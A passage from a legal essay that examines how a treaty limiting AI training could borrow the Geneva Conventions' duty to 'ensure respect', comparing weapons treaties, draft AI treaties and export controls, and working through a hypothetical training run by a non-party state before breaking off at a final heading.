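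Winning in this way would leave Nicaragua with little basis for compensation, because the Court could declare that Germany had been careless with its licences, but not that German weapons had helped to kill anyone.

### Exports of military AI

The cases so far concern aircraft parts, missiles and shells. *Military AI and Common Article 1*, a 2026 essay by Roscini, applies the same duty to AI that armed forces use in war. The essay assumes that the external duty exists without defending it, so its conclusions about other states' conduct depend on that assumption. They also concern only armed conflict and do not limit civilian AI development.

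On Roscini's reading, a state must not provide AI systems, technical expertise, operational data or intelligence if it can foresee that the recipient will use them in breach of humanitarian law. Suppose state B is bombing a city and wants help choosing targets. State A could sell B a program that ranks buildings by how likely they are to contain fighters. A could also send engineers to adjust a program B already has, or hand over phone-location records for the program to analyse. Or A could run its own model on satellite images and send B only a list of addresses.

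Any of these could contribute to the same unlawful strike, but the existing rules treat them differently. The Arms Trade Treaty would cover the program if it were built into a drone or missile, but the treaty was not written for software sold separately, and it does not cover the engineers, the records or the list. The EU Common Position is broader because it includes military technology. Article 16 of the rules on state responsibility could apply to all four kinds of help, but only if B is a state and A has the necessary knowledge or intent. If the ICRC's reading is right, Common Article 1 would cover the help that these rules leave out.

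The table separates what the law already requires from what scholars propose.

| Claim about military AI | Status |
|---|---|
| A state's forces must obey humanitarian law when they use AI | Settled |
| A state must check that a new weapon is lawful | Settled for parties to Protocol I, under its Article 36 |
| A state may not knowingly help another state commit violations by supplying AI | Settled in principle; lawyers dispute how much it must know or intend |
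| A state must assess the risk before it exports military AI | Settled where arms-export rules cover the item; otherwise an extension of the ICRC's reading |
| A state must make developers assess military AI against humanitarian law | Roscini's proposal |
| A state must keep reviewing its own AI systems while they are in use | Roscini's proposal, based on Article 36 and Common Article 1 |
| A state must reassess an export licence when the AI system changes | Disputed even for ordinary arms |

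AI could also make the external duty more demanding by helping states detect violations. Roscini suggests using it to search satellite images and public sources for patterns of unlawful attacks. A government that could do this easily would find it harder to claim that it could not have known what its customer was doing.

### Duties to regulate companies

Private companies design and maintain much of the AI that armies use. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a company's conduct does not normally count as an act of the state where it is based, so a government would usually be responsible only for its own part in a software firm's careless sale, such as licensing it.

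Roscini argues that Common Article 1 goes further and requires governments to regulate these firms with due diligence. He wants laws that make developers assess military AI against humanitarian law from the design stage and correct foreseeable problems such as inaccurate training data. He also wants governments to use their purchasing contracts to demand testing, legal review and monitoring after delivery. In his view, developers should have to explain a system's limits to its users, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation over one's own judgment.

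These are sensible measures, but it is less clear that the law already requires them. Roscini bases them on the internal duty, which even sceptics such as Schmitt and Watts extend to a state's own population. That basis works well for a company whose staff operate a targeting system in a war, because they could commit violations themselves, but less well for a firm that only sells software to a foreign army, because the army would commit any violations. Asking a government to stop the firm from contributing to the army's violations comes close to the disputed external duty, even though the firm is in the government's own country.

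### Systems that change after the sale

Unlike an artillery shell, an AI system may change between its sale and its use. Roscini notes that software updates, retraining and a new operating environment can alter its performance, which also depends on the data it receives. He concludes that a single legal review is not enough and that testing has to continue for as long as the system is in use.

He makes this argument about the systems a state uses itself, but it also applies to exports. Suppose state A assesses state B's targeting program in January, finds that it reliably distinguishes military trucks from ambulances, and grants a five-year licence. In June, B retrains the program on footage from a different city, and it begins to mark ambulances as targets. A's assessment was careful and correct, but it no longer describes the program B is using.

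Whether A must then reassess is the question that divided the Dutch Supreme Court and its Procurator General. Under the court's reading of the Arms Trade Treaty, A is only encouraged to reassess, but under the Procurator General's, it must do so if there is new evidence of a clear risk. Tladi's continuing duty of due diligence also supports reassessment, and Germany told the ICJ that its system provides for "constant reassessment". AI strengthens the case for a continuing duty because the product can change as well as the customer's conduct, which is the main thing that can change with an F-35 part.

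The supplier may also keep more control over AI than over a shell. If B's program runs on servers in A, or needs regular updates from a company there, A can order the company to suspend the service. Under the ICRC's approach, that influence would require A to do more.

Even before courts settle the point, a cautious government could license only the version it has tested, require the company to report any retraining, and require a new assessment before further updates. These conditions would be hard to enforce if B received a complete copy that it could run and retrain by itself. A might then have no practical way to correct a mistake after delivery, so it would have to consider before the sale how B might change the system.

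## What weapons treaties and draft AI treaties say about outsiders

Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions, but an AI treaty would probably begin with many non-parties. Common Article 1 offers little guidance on how to treat them. Weapons treaties offer more, because states with large arsenals have often refused to join them, and the drafters had to decide what the parties should do about those states.

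### Clauses in weapons treaties

The table sets out four clauses an AI treaty could copy, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Treaty | Operative words | What it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), Article 12 | Each party "shall encourage" non-parties to join | A positive duty, but only to promote membership |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), Article 21 | Each party must also "make its best efforts to discourage" non-parties from using cluster munitions | A positive duty about non-parties' conduct |
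| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Article I | Nuclear-weapon states may not "assist, encourage, or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire nuclear weapons | A negative duty for a few parties |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article I | No party may "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids | A negative duty for every party |

The nuclear ban treaty's clause on non-parties requires very little. A party must urge states such as France or India to sign, and it arguably meets that duty if its ambassador raises the subject in an informal conversation. The clause doesn't require anyone to object when a non-party builds more warheads.

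The cluster munitions convention contains the same duty to encourage membership, and it also requires parties to make their "best efforts" to discourage non-parties from using the weapons. This is a positive duty about what other states do, and the convention makes clear whose conduct it means, which Common Article 1 does not. "Best efforts" works much like due diligence. The duty covers only the use of cluster munitions, not making or stockpiling them. If an AI treaty copied this wording, the duty would not cover dangers that arise while a system is being trained, before anyone uses it.

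Article 21 also makes a large concession by letting parties take part in military operations with non-parties that might use cluster munitions, because many parties fight alongside the United States, which has not joined. The parties' own forces still may not use cluster munitions, or expressly request their use when they alone control the choice of munitions. Lawyers disagree about whether this concession loosens the convention's separate ban on assisting others.

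Scher and colleagues quote the Non-Proliferation Treaty's clause as a precedent for their own draft. Only the five recognised nuclear-weapon states owe the duty, and its ban on assistance covers only help to states without nuclear weapons. It therefore doesn't stop the United States from helping Britain improve its existing weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has neither limit. Its ban on helping "anyone" do what the treaty prohibits covers help to non-parties, companies and armed groups. It also covers encouragement as well as material help, as Common Article 1's negative duty does. Parties promise "never under any circumstances" to do what Article I forbids, so they cannot excuse a violation by saying the enemy did it first. The phrase "in all circumstances" in the Geneva Conventions has the same effect.

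This is the strongest of the four clauses in the sense that each party fully controls whether it complies. But it requires nothing of the parties when an outsider needs no help. If a non-party makes nerve gas in its own plants from its own chemicals, a party that only watches has not breached Article I.

The convention's trade rules make that kind of self-sufficiency harder. Parties may not supply non-parties with the most dangerous chemicals on its lists, and since 2000 they may not supply them with the second tier either. The rule depends only on whether the buyer's state has joined, so the seller doesn't have to guess what the buyer intends.

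### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Legal scholars generally count it as the first binding international treaty on AI. Under Article 25, parties are "encouraged, as appropriate, to assist States that are not Parties" in acting consistently with the convention and joining it (Council of Europe, 2024).

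This is close in content to the positive duty under Common Article 1, but it only encourages the parties to act. Even the nuclear ban treaty's clause is stronger, because it requires its parties to encourage other states.

Even a firm duty in the same place would do little to limit AI development. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In most cases, the convention would not apply to even the world's most capable model until the company that trained it released it.

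Some outsiders would also find it hard to join. A state that neither belongs to the Council of Europe nor helped negotiate the text can join only once the convention is in force, and only if all existing parties agree to invite it.

The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification. The European Union ratified in May 2026, but it is not a member state, so three member states still have to ratify. Even if the missing ratifications all arrived in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

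Signature has some legal effect, because a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) ("Easy to sign, harder to keep") reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now works mostly as a signal of support. The interim obligation makes no practical difference to Article 25, since a state can hardly defeat a clause that only encourages it.

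### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thinks that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. It has drafted two main versions of a treaty to prevent this. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a global agency overseen by a 15-member council. The version that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 gives control to the United States and China instead. The clause on non-parties in Article I is almost the same in both, and the table uses the website's wording.

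| Clause | Operative words | What it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Article I | Parties shall "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other parties against development in non-party states | A duty not to obstruct |
| Article VI | Sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties have "a presumption of denial" | A negative duty |
| Article VIII | No party shall "assist, encourage, or share Banned Research" | A negative duty |
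| Article X | Parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous AI work in non-parties | No duty |
| Article XII | A party "may undertake Protective Actions" | A permission |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues did not simply copy it because they think the world could not survive even one breakout to superintelligence, wherever it happened. In their view, it is therefore not enough for parties to refrain from assisting, encouraging or inducing others to build it.

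The additional clause is weaker than this reasoning suggests because the word "or" lets a party comply by only staying out of the way. The clause therefore creates at most an unusual negative duty. Common Article 1's negative duty forbids helping the violator, whereas this one forbids obstructing states trying to stop the violator. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, confirms this reading by stating that Article I "does not oblige signatories to enforce this prohibition on non-signatories".

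Suppose state N stays outside the treaty and starts building a data centre for banned training. Party A asks other parties to search ships bound for N. Party P does not have to search any. But if P lets a ship carry the cargo under P's flag and turns away A's inspectors, P is probably impeding a reasonable measure. Sanctions are harder to classify. If A stops trading with N and P keeps buying N's oil, P has weakened the sanctions, but it has arguably only declined to assist. The draft does not define "impede" or "reasonable", and governments would probably argue about those words as they have about "ensure respect".

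Article X is also surprisingly lax about outsiders. It requires each party to use the satellites and other intelligence tools "at its disposal" to check compliance with the treaty, but makes it optional to look for dangerous projects in non-party states. The aim can't have been only to spare poor countries, because the words "at its disposal" already excuse a state that has no satellites.

The chip rules are much firmer. No party could sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, without the agency's authorisation, and the agency would normally refuse sales to non-parties. Sales of other advanced chips to non-parties would also need authorisation and tracking, although parties could trade those chips freely among themselves. The draft counts any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or finer as advanced, a very broad class, so staying outside the treaty would greatly restrict a state's access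 to chips. As with the trade rules on chemicals, the restrictions depend on whether the buyer is a party, which avoids the dispute over how much a supplier must know under Common Article 1.

Article VIII's ban on assisting research doesn't limit who the recipient is, so it covers help to non-parties. It extends to funding, teaching and publishing. Publishing matters most for outsiders, because a researcher who posts a banned training method online makes it available to all of them.

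Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status could keep it from joining an AI treaty. If it stayed out, the presumption of denial, read literally, would cut off new equipment for the factories the parties depend on. Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement like the one Taiwan has for nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States. That arrangement resembles the rule in Common Article 2 for a non-party that "accepts and applies" the Geneva Conventions.

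Article XII contains the draft's harshest measures, all of them optional. A party may take "Protective Actions" against any state, whether or not it has joined, if there is credible evidence that the state is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits or is about to do so. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It must publish a statement explaining the action's purpose, and the council reviews the action. When one party violates the treaty, the council can recommend that others take Protective Actions, but it can't order them to.

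The article imposes one duty on parties, which is not to treat another party's measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. By joining, a state agrees in advance to tolerate certain attacks, including on itself. State N has not agreed to this, and a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it. Against N, party A has only the rights it already had under the UN Charter. The draft relies on a pre-emptive form of self-defence that many governments reject, whereas Common Article 1 gives no right to use force.

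The draft also covers parties that withdraw. Under Article XV, a state may leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it has to send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment out of the country, or make them permanently inoperable under the agency's supervision. After leaving, it remains a possible target of Protective Actions. On paper this closes the route that North Korea took, although a government determined to leave might keep its chips anyway.

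### The 2023 draft for a compute cap

An earlier draft treaty contains much less about outsiders. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation, initially 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The treaty would take effect after only two ratifications, so at first nearly every state could be a non-party.

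Even so, the draft has no article on non-parties and no ban on assisting, encouraging or inducing anyone. Parties would have to prohibit the "transfer" of systems above the cap, which is a narrow negative duty. A party could not let a company give a finished system to an outsider, but it could let the company sell that outsider ten thousand chips to train its own.

Two looser provisions might extend further. They require parties to report evidence of dangerous AI development and to "investigate credible threats", and neither duty is confined to a party's own territory. Together they probably create a small positive duty concerning outsiders, which is to gather information and pass it on.

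The other provision, Article V, resembles Common Article 1. Each party undertakes "to take appropriate measures to ensure the enforcement of this treaty", but the wording leaves open whose compliance it must secure. The rest of the article covers a party's own hardware and inspections on its own soil, which favours an internal reading. A lawyer who knew the debate over Common Article 1 could still argue for an external one. Drafters could avoid that debate by stating whose conduct the duty covers.

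### What governments have proposed

Several governments called for international rules on AI in the second half of 2026. Their proposals so far are mostly principles and invitations to talk, so they contain little to place on the scale above.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that states had to consider every option, among them "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also said it was too late to call for a halt. His wording on the convention is more tentative than the headline of Garekar's (2026) report, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a common international legal framework. According to Garekar, a declaration led by Finland and Norway that week called for binding international oversight of the most advanced models. According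 to Aguirre's (2026) *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, 22 countries backed the declaration, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester" accord on AI. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول* (2026) ("The world at a turning point") reports that the accord would commit states to keeping humans able to intervene, making developers report risks and incidents, and letting independent experts evaluate models. It is still a proposal, and Britain does not intend it to stop AI development.

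China has got further with a different kind of treaty. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that on 16 July the signatories, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, founded a body headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance, and Xinhua mentions no limit on what members may build.

Trager (2026) sees little hope for now that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, will accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("How to slow the AI race"), a *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted in Greek, he recommends a new international body to set standards instead.

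At an AI safety summit in Barbados in late 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wants it in place by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. French President Emmanuel Macron made the suggestion closest to an outsider clause in a video message to the summit. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed. If a treaty included that condition, each party would have to keep its market closed to those who refused, much as MIRI's draft would have parties withhold chips.

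## Could an AI treaty contain a duty to ensure respect?

An AI treaty could borrow some of the promises in Common Article 1 more easily than others. A party could promise not to help anyone exceed a limit on AI training, much as parties to the Geneva Conventions promise not to help anyone shoot prisoners. It would be much harder for a party to promise to keep its own limits whatever its rivals do.

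### A 29-day training run

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the limit in the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website. State N has not joined. A company there starts a run of 5 × 10^24 operations on 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume the company gets 40 percent of that speed. The length of the run is then:

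5 × 10^24 ÷ (5,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The run passes the treaty's limit on the sixth day. With 10,000 chips, the company would finish in about 15 days.

This is a modest project by current standards. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10^24 operations. By then, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to MIRI. Scher and colleagues still want a low limit, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computation.

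### A state that never made the promise

N breaks no treaty by training its model. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations or rights "for a third State without its consent". A "third State" here is any State that is not a party to the treaty. Under Article 35, a treaty can impose an obligation on N only if the parties intend this and N "expressly accepts that obligation in writing". *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the matching rule for international organisations, reports that the drafters hardly debated the principle and argued mostly about its consequences and exceptions.

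When a government tries to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions by pressing a belligerent to stop shooting prisoners, it is asking that belligerent to keep a promise that every state has made. N, a state outside the AI treaty, has made no promise about AI, so it has no obligation to respect. If drafters copied the Geneva wording, the duty would probably cover only violations by other parties. To cover N as well, they would have to describe the conduct the duty applies to, for example as "training above the limit by any State".

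The treaty can still govern how its parties treat N. If party A promises the other parties not to sell chips to N, N loses a supplier but takes on no obligation.

Because N is not bound by the treaty, the parties have fewer lawful ways to put pressure on it. Countermeasures are lawful only in response to a wrongful act. If another party broke the AI treaty, A might be able to suspend an aviation agreement with it. A cannot do that to N merely because N trained a model, unless the aviation agreement has a security exception that covers the case. The parties can still take measures that break no obligation, such as refusing to sell to N or cutting voluntary aid.

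Customary law might bind N where the treaty does not. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *‘Handle with Care’* that this principle applies to AI, including harm that private companies cause, and that it covers acts a state should have known about as well as those it did know about.

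The Court relied partly on the same principle in July 2025, when it advised that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system. *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* (Mayer, 2026) explains that this duty binds every state, even one outside the climate treaties. A state that neither joins the treaties nor cooperates in an equivalent way carries "the full burden" of showing that its policies comply with the duty.

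A court could reason similarly about AI, but the analogy has weak points. Training a model injures nobody by itself, and experts disagree about which models are dangerous. Customary law would also be unlikely to set a numerical limit. Mayer quotes Judge Georg Nolte's view that the general customary duty cannot by itself produce "fixed quantitative" obligations to cut emissions. On that reasoning, N might owe other states a duty to develop AI carefully, but not a duty to stay within a limit of 10^24 operations.

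The outsider could also be far more powerful than N. In November 2026 President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He and Xi Jinping had agreed in September to a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither has an enforcement or verification mechanism. If the United States stayed outside a treaty, the parties could do much less to limit anyone's access to chips, because American companies design most of them.

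### Help that the parties can withhold

The negative duty transfers best to an AI treaty. Each party would promise not to supply chips, computing power, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or expertise for prohibited training anywhere. The table shows how far a government controls each of these.

| Kind of help | What a party can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | License each export | Chips already sold, and resale through other countries |
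| Rented computing | Order a company to cut off a customer, even during a run | Customers who use shell companies or split the work among providers |
| Model weights | Forbid their release | Weights that people have already downloaded |
| Expertise | Forbid paid work for a prohibited project | Emigration, and methods that researchers have already published |

Chips raise the same difficulty as artillery shells, because most buyers want them for lawful purposes. A limit on quantity would help. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a compute threshold as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. The draft on the book's website requires parties to declare and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations at 40 percent utilisation.

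If a treaty used that threshold for exports too, a hospital in N could buy eight chips without much risk. The seller's government would still have to notice if N's company placed hundreds of small orders through different buyers.

Weights are harder to deal with, because a company can start from a published model and do much less training itself. The website draft therefore sets a lower limit of 10^23 operations on further training of an existing model. N is not bound by that limit either, so the parties' only reliable protection is to stop the release of weights that would give N a large head start.

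Restrictions on expertise would cause parties the most trouble domestically. In a post about states outside its proposed agreement, MIRI argues that relatively few people can advance the most capable AI, so even a handful of emigrants could matter. It proposes that researchers should face possible arrest if they cross the parties' red lines from a non-party's territory, and it would fund jobs for researchers in safer fields.

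Offering scientists jobs is easier to defend than arresting them. Human rights law protects the freedom to leave one's country, and democracies might refuse to join a treaty that treated emigrating scientists as suspects. A ban on knowingly working for a prohibited project would be closer to the negative duty in Common Article 1 and would not restrict other researchers.

### Finding out in time

A party cannot press N to stop a training run it doesn't know about. War crimes usually leave bodies, witnesses and damaged buildings, but the main trace of a training run is its electricity use. At about 700 watts each, N's 5,000 chips draw 3.5 megawatts before cooling. The largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, so intelligence agencies could easily overlook N's.

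Export controls alone do not close this gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines the American controls on sales of advanced chips to China. These controls depend on someone being able to check what buyers do with the chips, detect resale through other countries, and stop restricted customers from renting equivalent computing, but they provide none of those abilities.

Under the website draft, parties would know much more about one another than about N. They would have to update a register of their large clusters at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and admit inspectors within 24 hours of a challenge, while N would have none of these duties. Even among parties, a 29-day run could start and finish between two updates, so the draft also requires continuous monitoring at declared sites.

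An AI treaty could judge each party by what it should have known, and list the checks it must make. Chip sellers would keep records of their buyers, rental companies would identify their customers and report very large jobs, and governments would pass on credible warnings within a few days. A party that did all this would have met its duty even if it missed N's run, but one that never asked its companies anything would have breached it.

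Mayer reads the Court's climate opinion as hinting at a similar method, in which judges could look at a set of indicators, such as whether a state has targets and policies consistent with them. If a state repeatedly failed to take the expected steps, a court could presume that it was not being diligent unless it proved otherwise. This method would suit an AI treaty better than the ICRC's general factors, because negotiators could agree on the indicators before anyone accused a particular government.

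### Influence over outsiders

The positive duty would require parties to use lawful influence to stop prohibited training, in proportion to the influence they have. In most wars, influence is spread among allies, neighbours, arms suppliers and trading partners, whereas a few states have most of the influence over AI hardware.

MIRI describes a narrow supply chain for AI chips. American companies design most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Two South Korean companies and an American one dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. On this basis, the Netherlands, with about 18 million people, could have a greater duty to ensure respect than India or Brazil.

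This concentration makes the duty more practical, because negotiators could name the states that matter most and agree on what each must do. But those states would bear most of the cost, since their companies would lose sales, and they might demand compensation for joining. MIRI expects the cost of monitoring outsiders to deter some smaller countries, but a duty that depends on a state's means would require little of them.

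A government can influence N with offers as well as threats, so one that had something N wanted and never offered it would not have made much of an effort. MIRI suggests giving states access to the coalition's computing for beneficial uses if they join. If N mainly wants AI for its hospitals and universities, an offer of supervised computing could work better than sanctions.

The record in humanitarian law gives reason not to expect too much from a duty to ensure respect. Dormann and Serralvo recount that after the killing of civilians in the Syrian city of Houla in May 2012, almost a dozen countries expelled Syria's diplomats. In 2014 the European Union invoked Common Article 1 at the UN General Assembly and called compliance in Syria a "collective obligation", but the war and its atrocities continued for years.

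In war, pressure that only partly works is still very valuable because it may save some prisoners. It can be of some use in AI too, since delay gives governments and safety researchers time. But if Scher and colleagues are right that nobody could survive a single breakout to superintelligence, catastrophe could follow even if every party made reasonable efforts. A due diligence duty can support firm controls on chips and computing, but it is a poor substitute for them.

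### When another party cheats

A state that feeds its prisoners makes them better off even if the enemy starves the prisoners it holds. Restraint in AI, however, may lose its value when someone else cheats. If party A stops at the limit while party R secretly trains a system a hundred times larger, A's restraint may achieve little except to leave A behind.

The value of continued restraint depends on which danger A fears. If A fears that R will gain a military advantage, restraint makes the problem worse. If A fears that any sufficiently capable system could escape human control, restraint keeps some value, because a second unsafe project would add to the risk from the first. Few governments would be comfortable relying on that argument while a rival pulled ahead.

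The law of treaties already treats disarmament and humanitarian protections differently. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets a party suspend a treaty for itself if another party's serious breach radically changes every party's position. The International Law Commission had disarmament treaties in mind when it drafted that rule, and Article 60 exempts humanitarian protections from it. Limits on AI development are much closer to disarmament than to those protections.

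An AI treaty can still make the external duty unconditional, because that duty and the training limit are separate promises. In Common Article 1, "in all circumstances" applies both to respecting the Conventions and to ensuring respect for them. The negotiators of an AI treaty could apply the phrase only to ensuring respect. A would promise to keep the limit unless the treaty's council suspended it after a serious violation. A would also promise never to help anyone exceed the limit, and to keep trying to stop violations after they had begun.

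The promise to respond to cheating would be useless if it lapsed whenever somebody cheated. It would also be relatively easy for A to keep. Suppose inspectors catch R cheating, and the council responds by letting the other parties train systems with up to 10^25 operations. A can now build larger systems, but it still has strong reason not to sell chips to R.

The external duty should apply only to training that exceeds the limits in force at the time. If it still referred to the old limit, every other party would have to press A to stop a run that the council had just allowed.

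Article 60 would not apply to N's run, because a non-party cannot breach the treaty. Unless the treaty provided for this case, a worried party would have to withdraw or argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Letting the council raise the limits in response to an outsider would be safer than letting each government decide alone when to leave the treaty.

### Whether "ensure" would permit an attack

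Some governments would fear that a duty to "ensure" limits on AI could become an excuse for bombing data centres. Common Article 1 does not justify force, as the ICRC accepts, and Dormann and Serralvo deny that it supports a right of humanitarian intervention.

The UN Charter leads to the same result for AI. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force against another state. The two established exceptions are Security Council authorisation and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Article 103 makes Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty, so the parties to an AI treaty could not agree on a third exception and use it against N.

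Some states also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but N's training run would be a weak case for it even under their view. Since 2025, anyone has been able to download a model trained at about that scale, and no government treated its release as an armed attack.

The fear still has some basis, because the website draft treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. N's modest run would therefore be open to Protective Actions, which can include bombing as a last resort. MIRI's post also cites the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as an example of how states can deal with a country that seeks dangerous technology.

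Governments have stretched disarmament rules before. In 2003 the United States and Britain justified invading Iraq by citing its failure to meet disarmament obligations that the Security Council had imposed. They relied on the Council's resolutions, and MIRI's draft relies on self-defence. Neither argument needs a duty to ensure respect, so leaving the duty out of an AI treaty would not prevent them.

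A carefully worded duty might make an attack less likely, because it would give parties peaceful ways to act early. It should state that it does not authorise force, and it should also rule out sabotage by cyberattack and the seizure of foreign ships without consent, since a government might claim that these fall short of force.

### What three parties would owe

Now suppose the treaty contains both the negative and the positive duty. N's company owns 3,000 of its chips, which it bought from a manufacturer in party A before the treaty took effect. It rents the other 2,000 in a data centre in party B, and the link between the two sites is fast enough to train one model across both. Party C has no ties to N and no chip industry. At the end of the tenth day, an employee of the rental company warns B's government, which tells the other parties.

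A's sale did not breach the treaty, because the treaty did not yet bind A. A must now block new chips, spare parts and technical support for the company. It should tell the other parties what it sold, to help them estimate how long the run will take. It should also warn N that N will get no more chips unless the run stops. This threat may not work quickly, because chips take years to wear out or become obsolete and the company needs only a few more weeks.

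If A had sold the chips after the treaty took effect, it would also have to show that it had checked the buyer properly. A careful check would probably be enough even if a skilled smuggler got past it, but collecting a form that nobody read would not.

B must order the rental company to cut N's company off immediately. The ordinary training ban probably requires this anyway, because part of the run is taking place in B. The external duty would matter more if B's company kept the rented chips in another non-party. B would then have to use its authority over the company and, if local law interfered, make reasonable efforts to find another solution.

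Cutting off the rented chips gives the parties about 13 more days to bargain with N. By the end of the tenth day, the company has completed about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. With only its own 3,000 chips, it needs another 32 days to finish, so the run ends on day 42 instead of day 29.

C can do little except support a joint response. But its negative duty is important, because N's company will be looking for 2,000 replacement chips. If a small data centre in C rents the company those chips without asking questions, C undoes what B has achieved.

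If N ignores everyone and finishes the model, all three parties may have met their duties. The company can then easily copy the model or sell access to it. The treaty should therefore also stop parties from hosting the model or buying access to it. MIRI proposes import bans on AI services from non-parties, partly so that companies there cannot undercut competitors that follow the rules. A ban covering only models that exceeded the treaty's limits would be easier to justify to N, which could still sell everything else.

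### Illustrative wordings

The wordings below are illustrations, and no government or organisation has proposed them. In each, "prohibited training" means training that exceeds the limits in force for parties, wherever it takes place and whoever does it.

| Illustration | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva copy | "The Parties undertake to respect and to ensure respect for this Treaty in all circumstances." | Repeats the ambiguity of 1949, probably leaves out non-parties, and makes the limits themselves unconditional |
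| Ban on help | "No Party shall in any way assist, encourage or induce anyone to carry out prohibited training." | A clear negative duty that covers help to outsiders |
| Duty to check | "Each Party shall stop persons under its jurisdiction from supplying chips, computing, model weights or expertise if it knows, or would know after making the checks in Annex A, that they will serve prohibited training." | Adds companies and a standard of knowledge |
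| Duty to consider | "On learning of prohibited training, each Party shall consider in good faith what lawful steps it can take, and report its decision to the Council within seven days." | A small positive duty that every state can meet |
| Duty to act | "Each Party shall use all lawful and peaceful means reasonably available to it, in proportion to its influence, to prevent and stop prohibited training." | The full positive duty |

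Any version except the one copied from the Geneva Conventions could include two more sentences: "These duties continue to apply when another Party violates this Treaty or the Council suspends a limit. They do not authorise force, sabotage or any other act contrary to international law."

The ban on help and the duty to check belong in almost any serious treaty. Among the positive duties, the duty to consider may be the best compromise. Its seven-day deadline would give parties a chance to respond within a 29-day run, and the Council could easily tell whether a government had reported. The duty would not make governments act, but a government with influence over N would have to explain to the others why it was not using that influence.

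### The case for leaving the duty out

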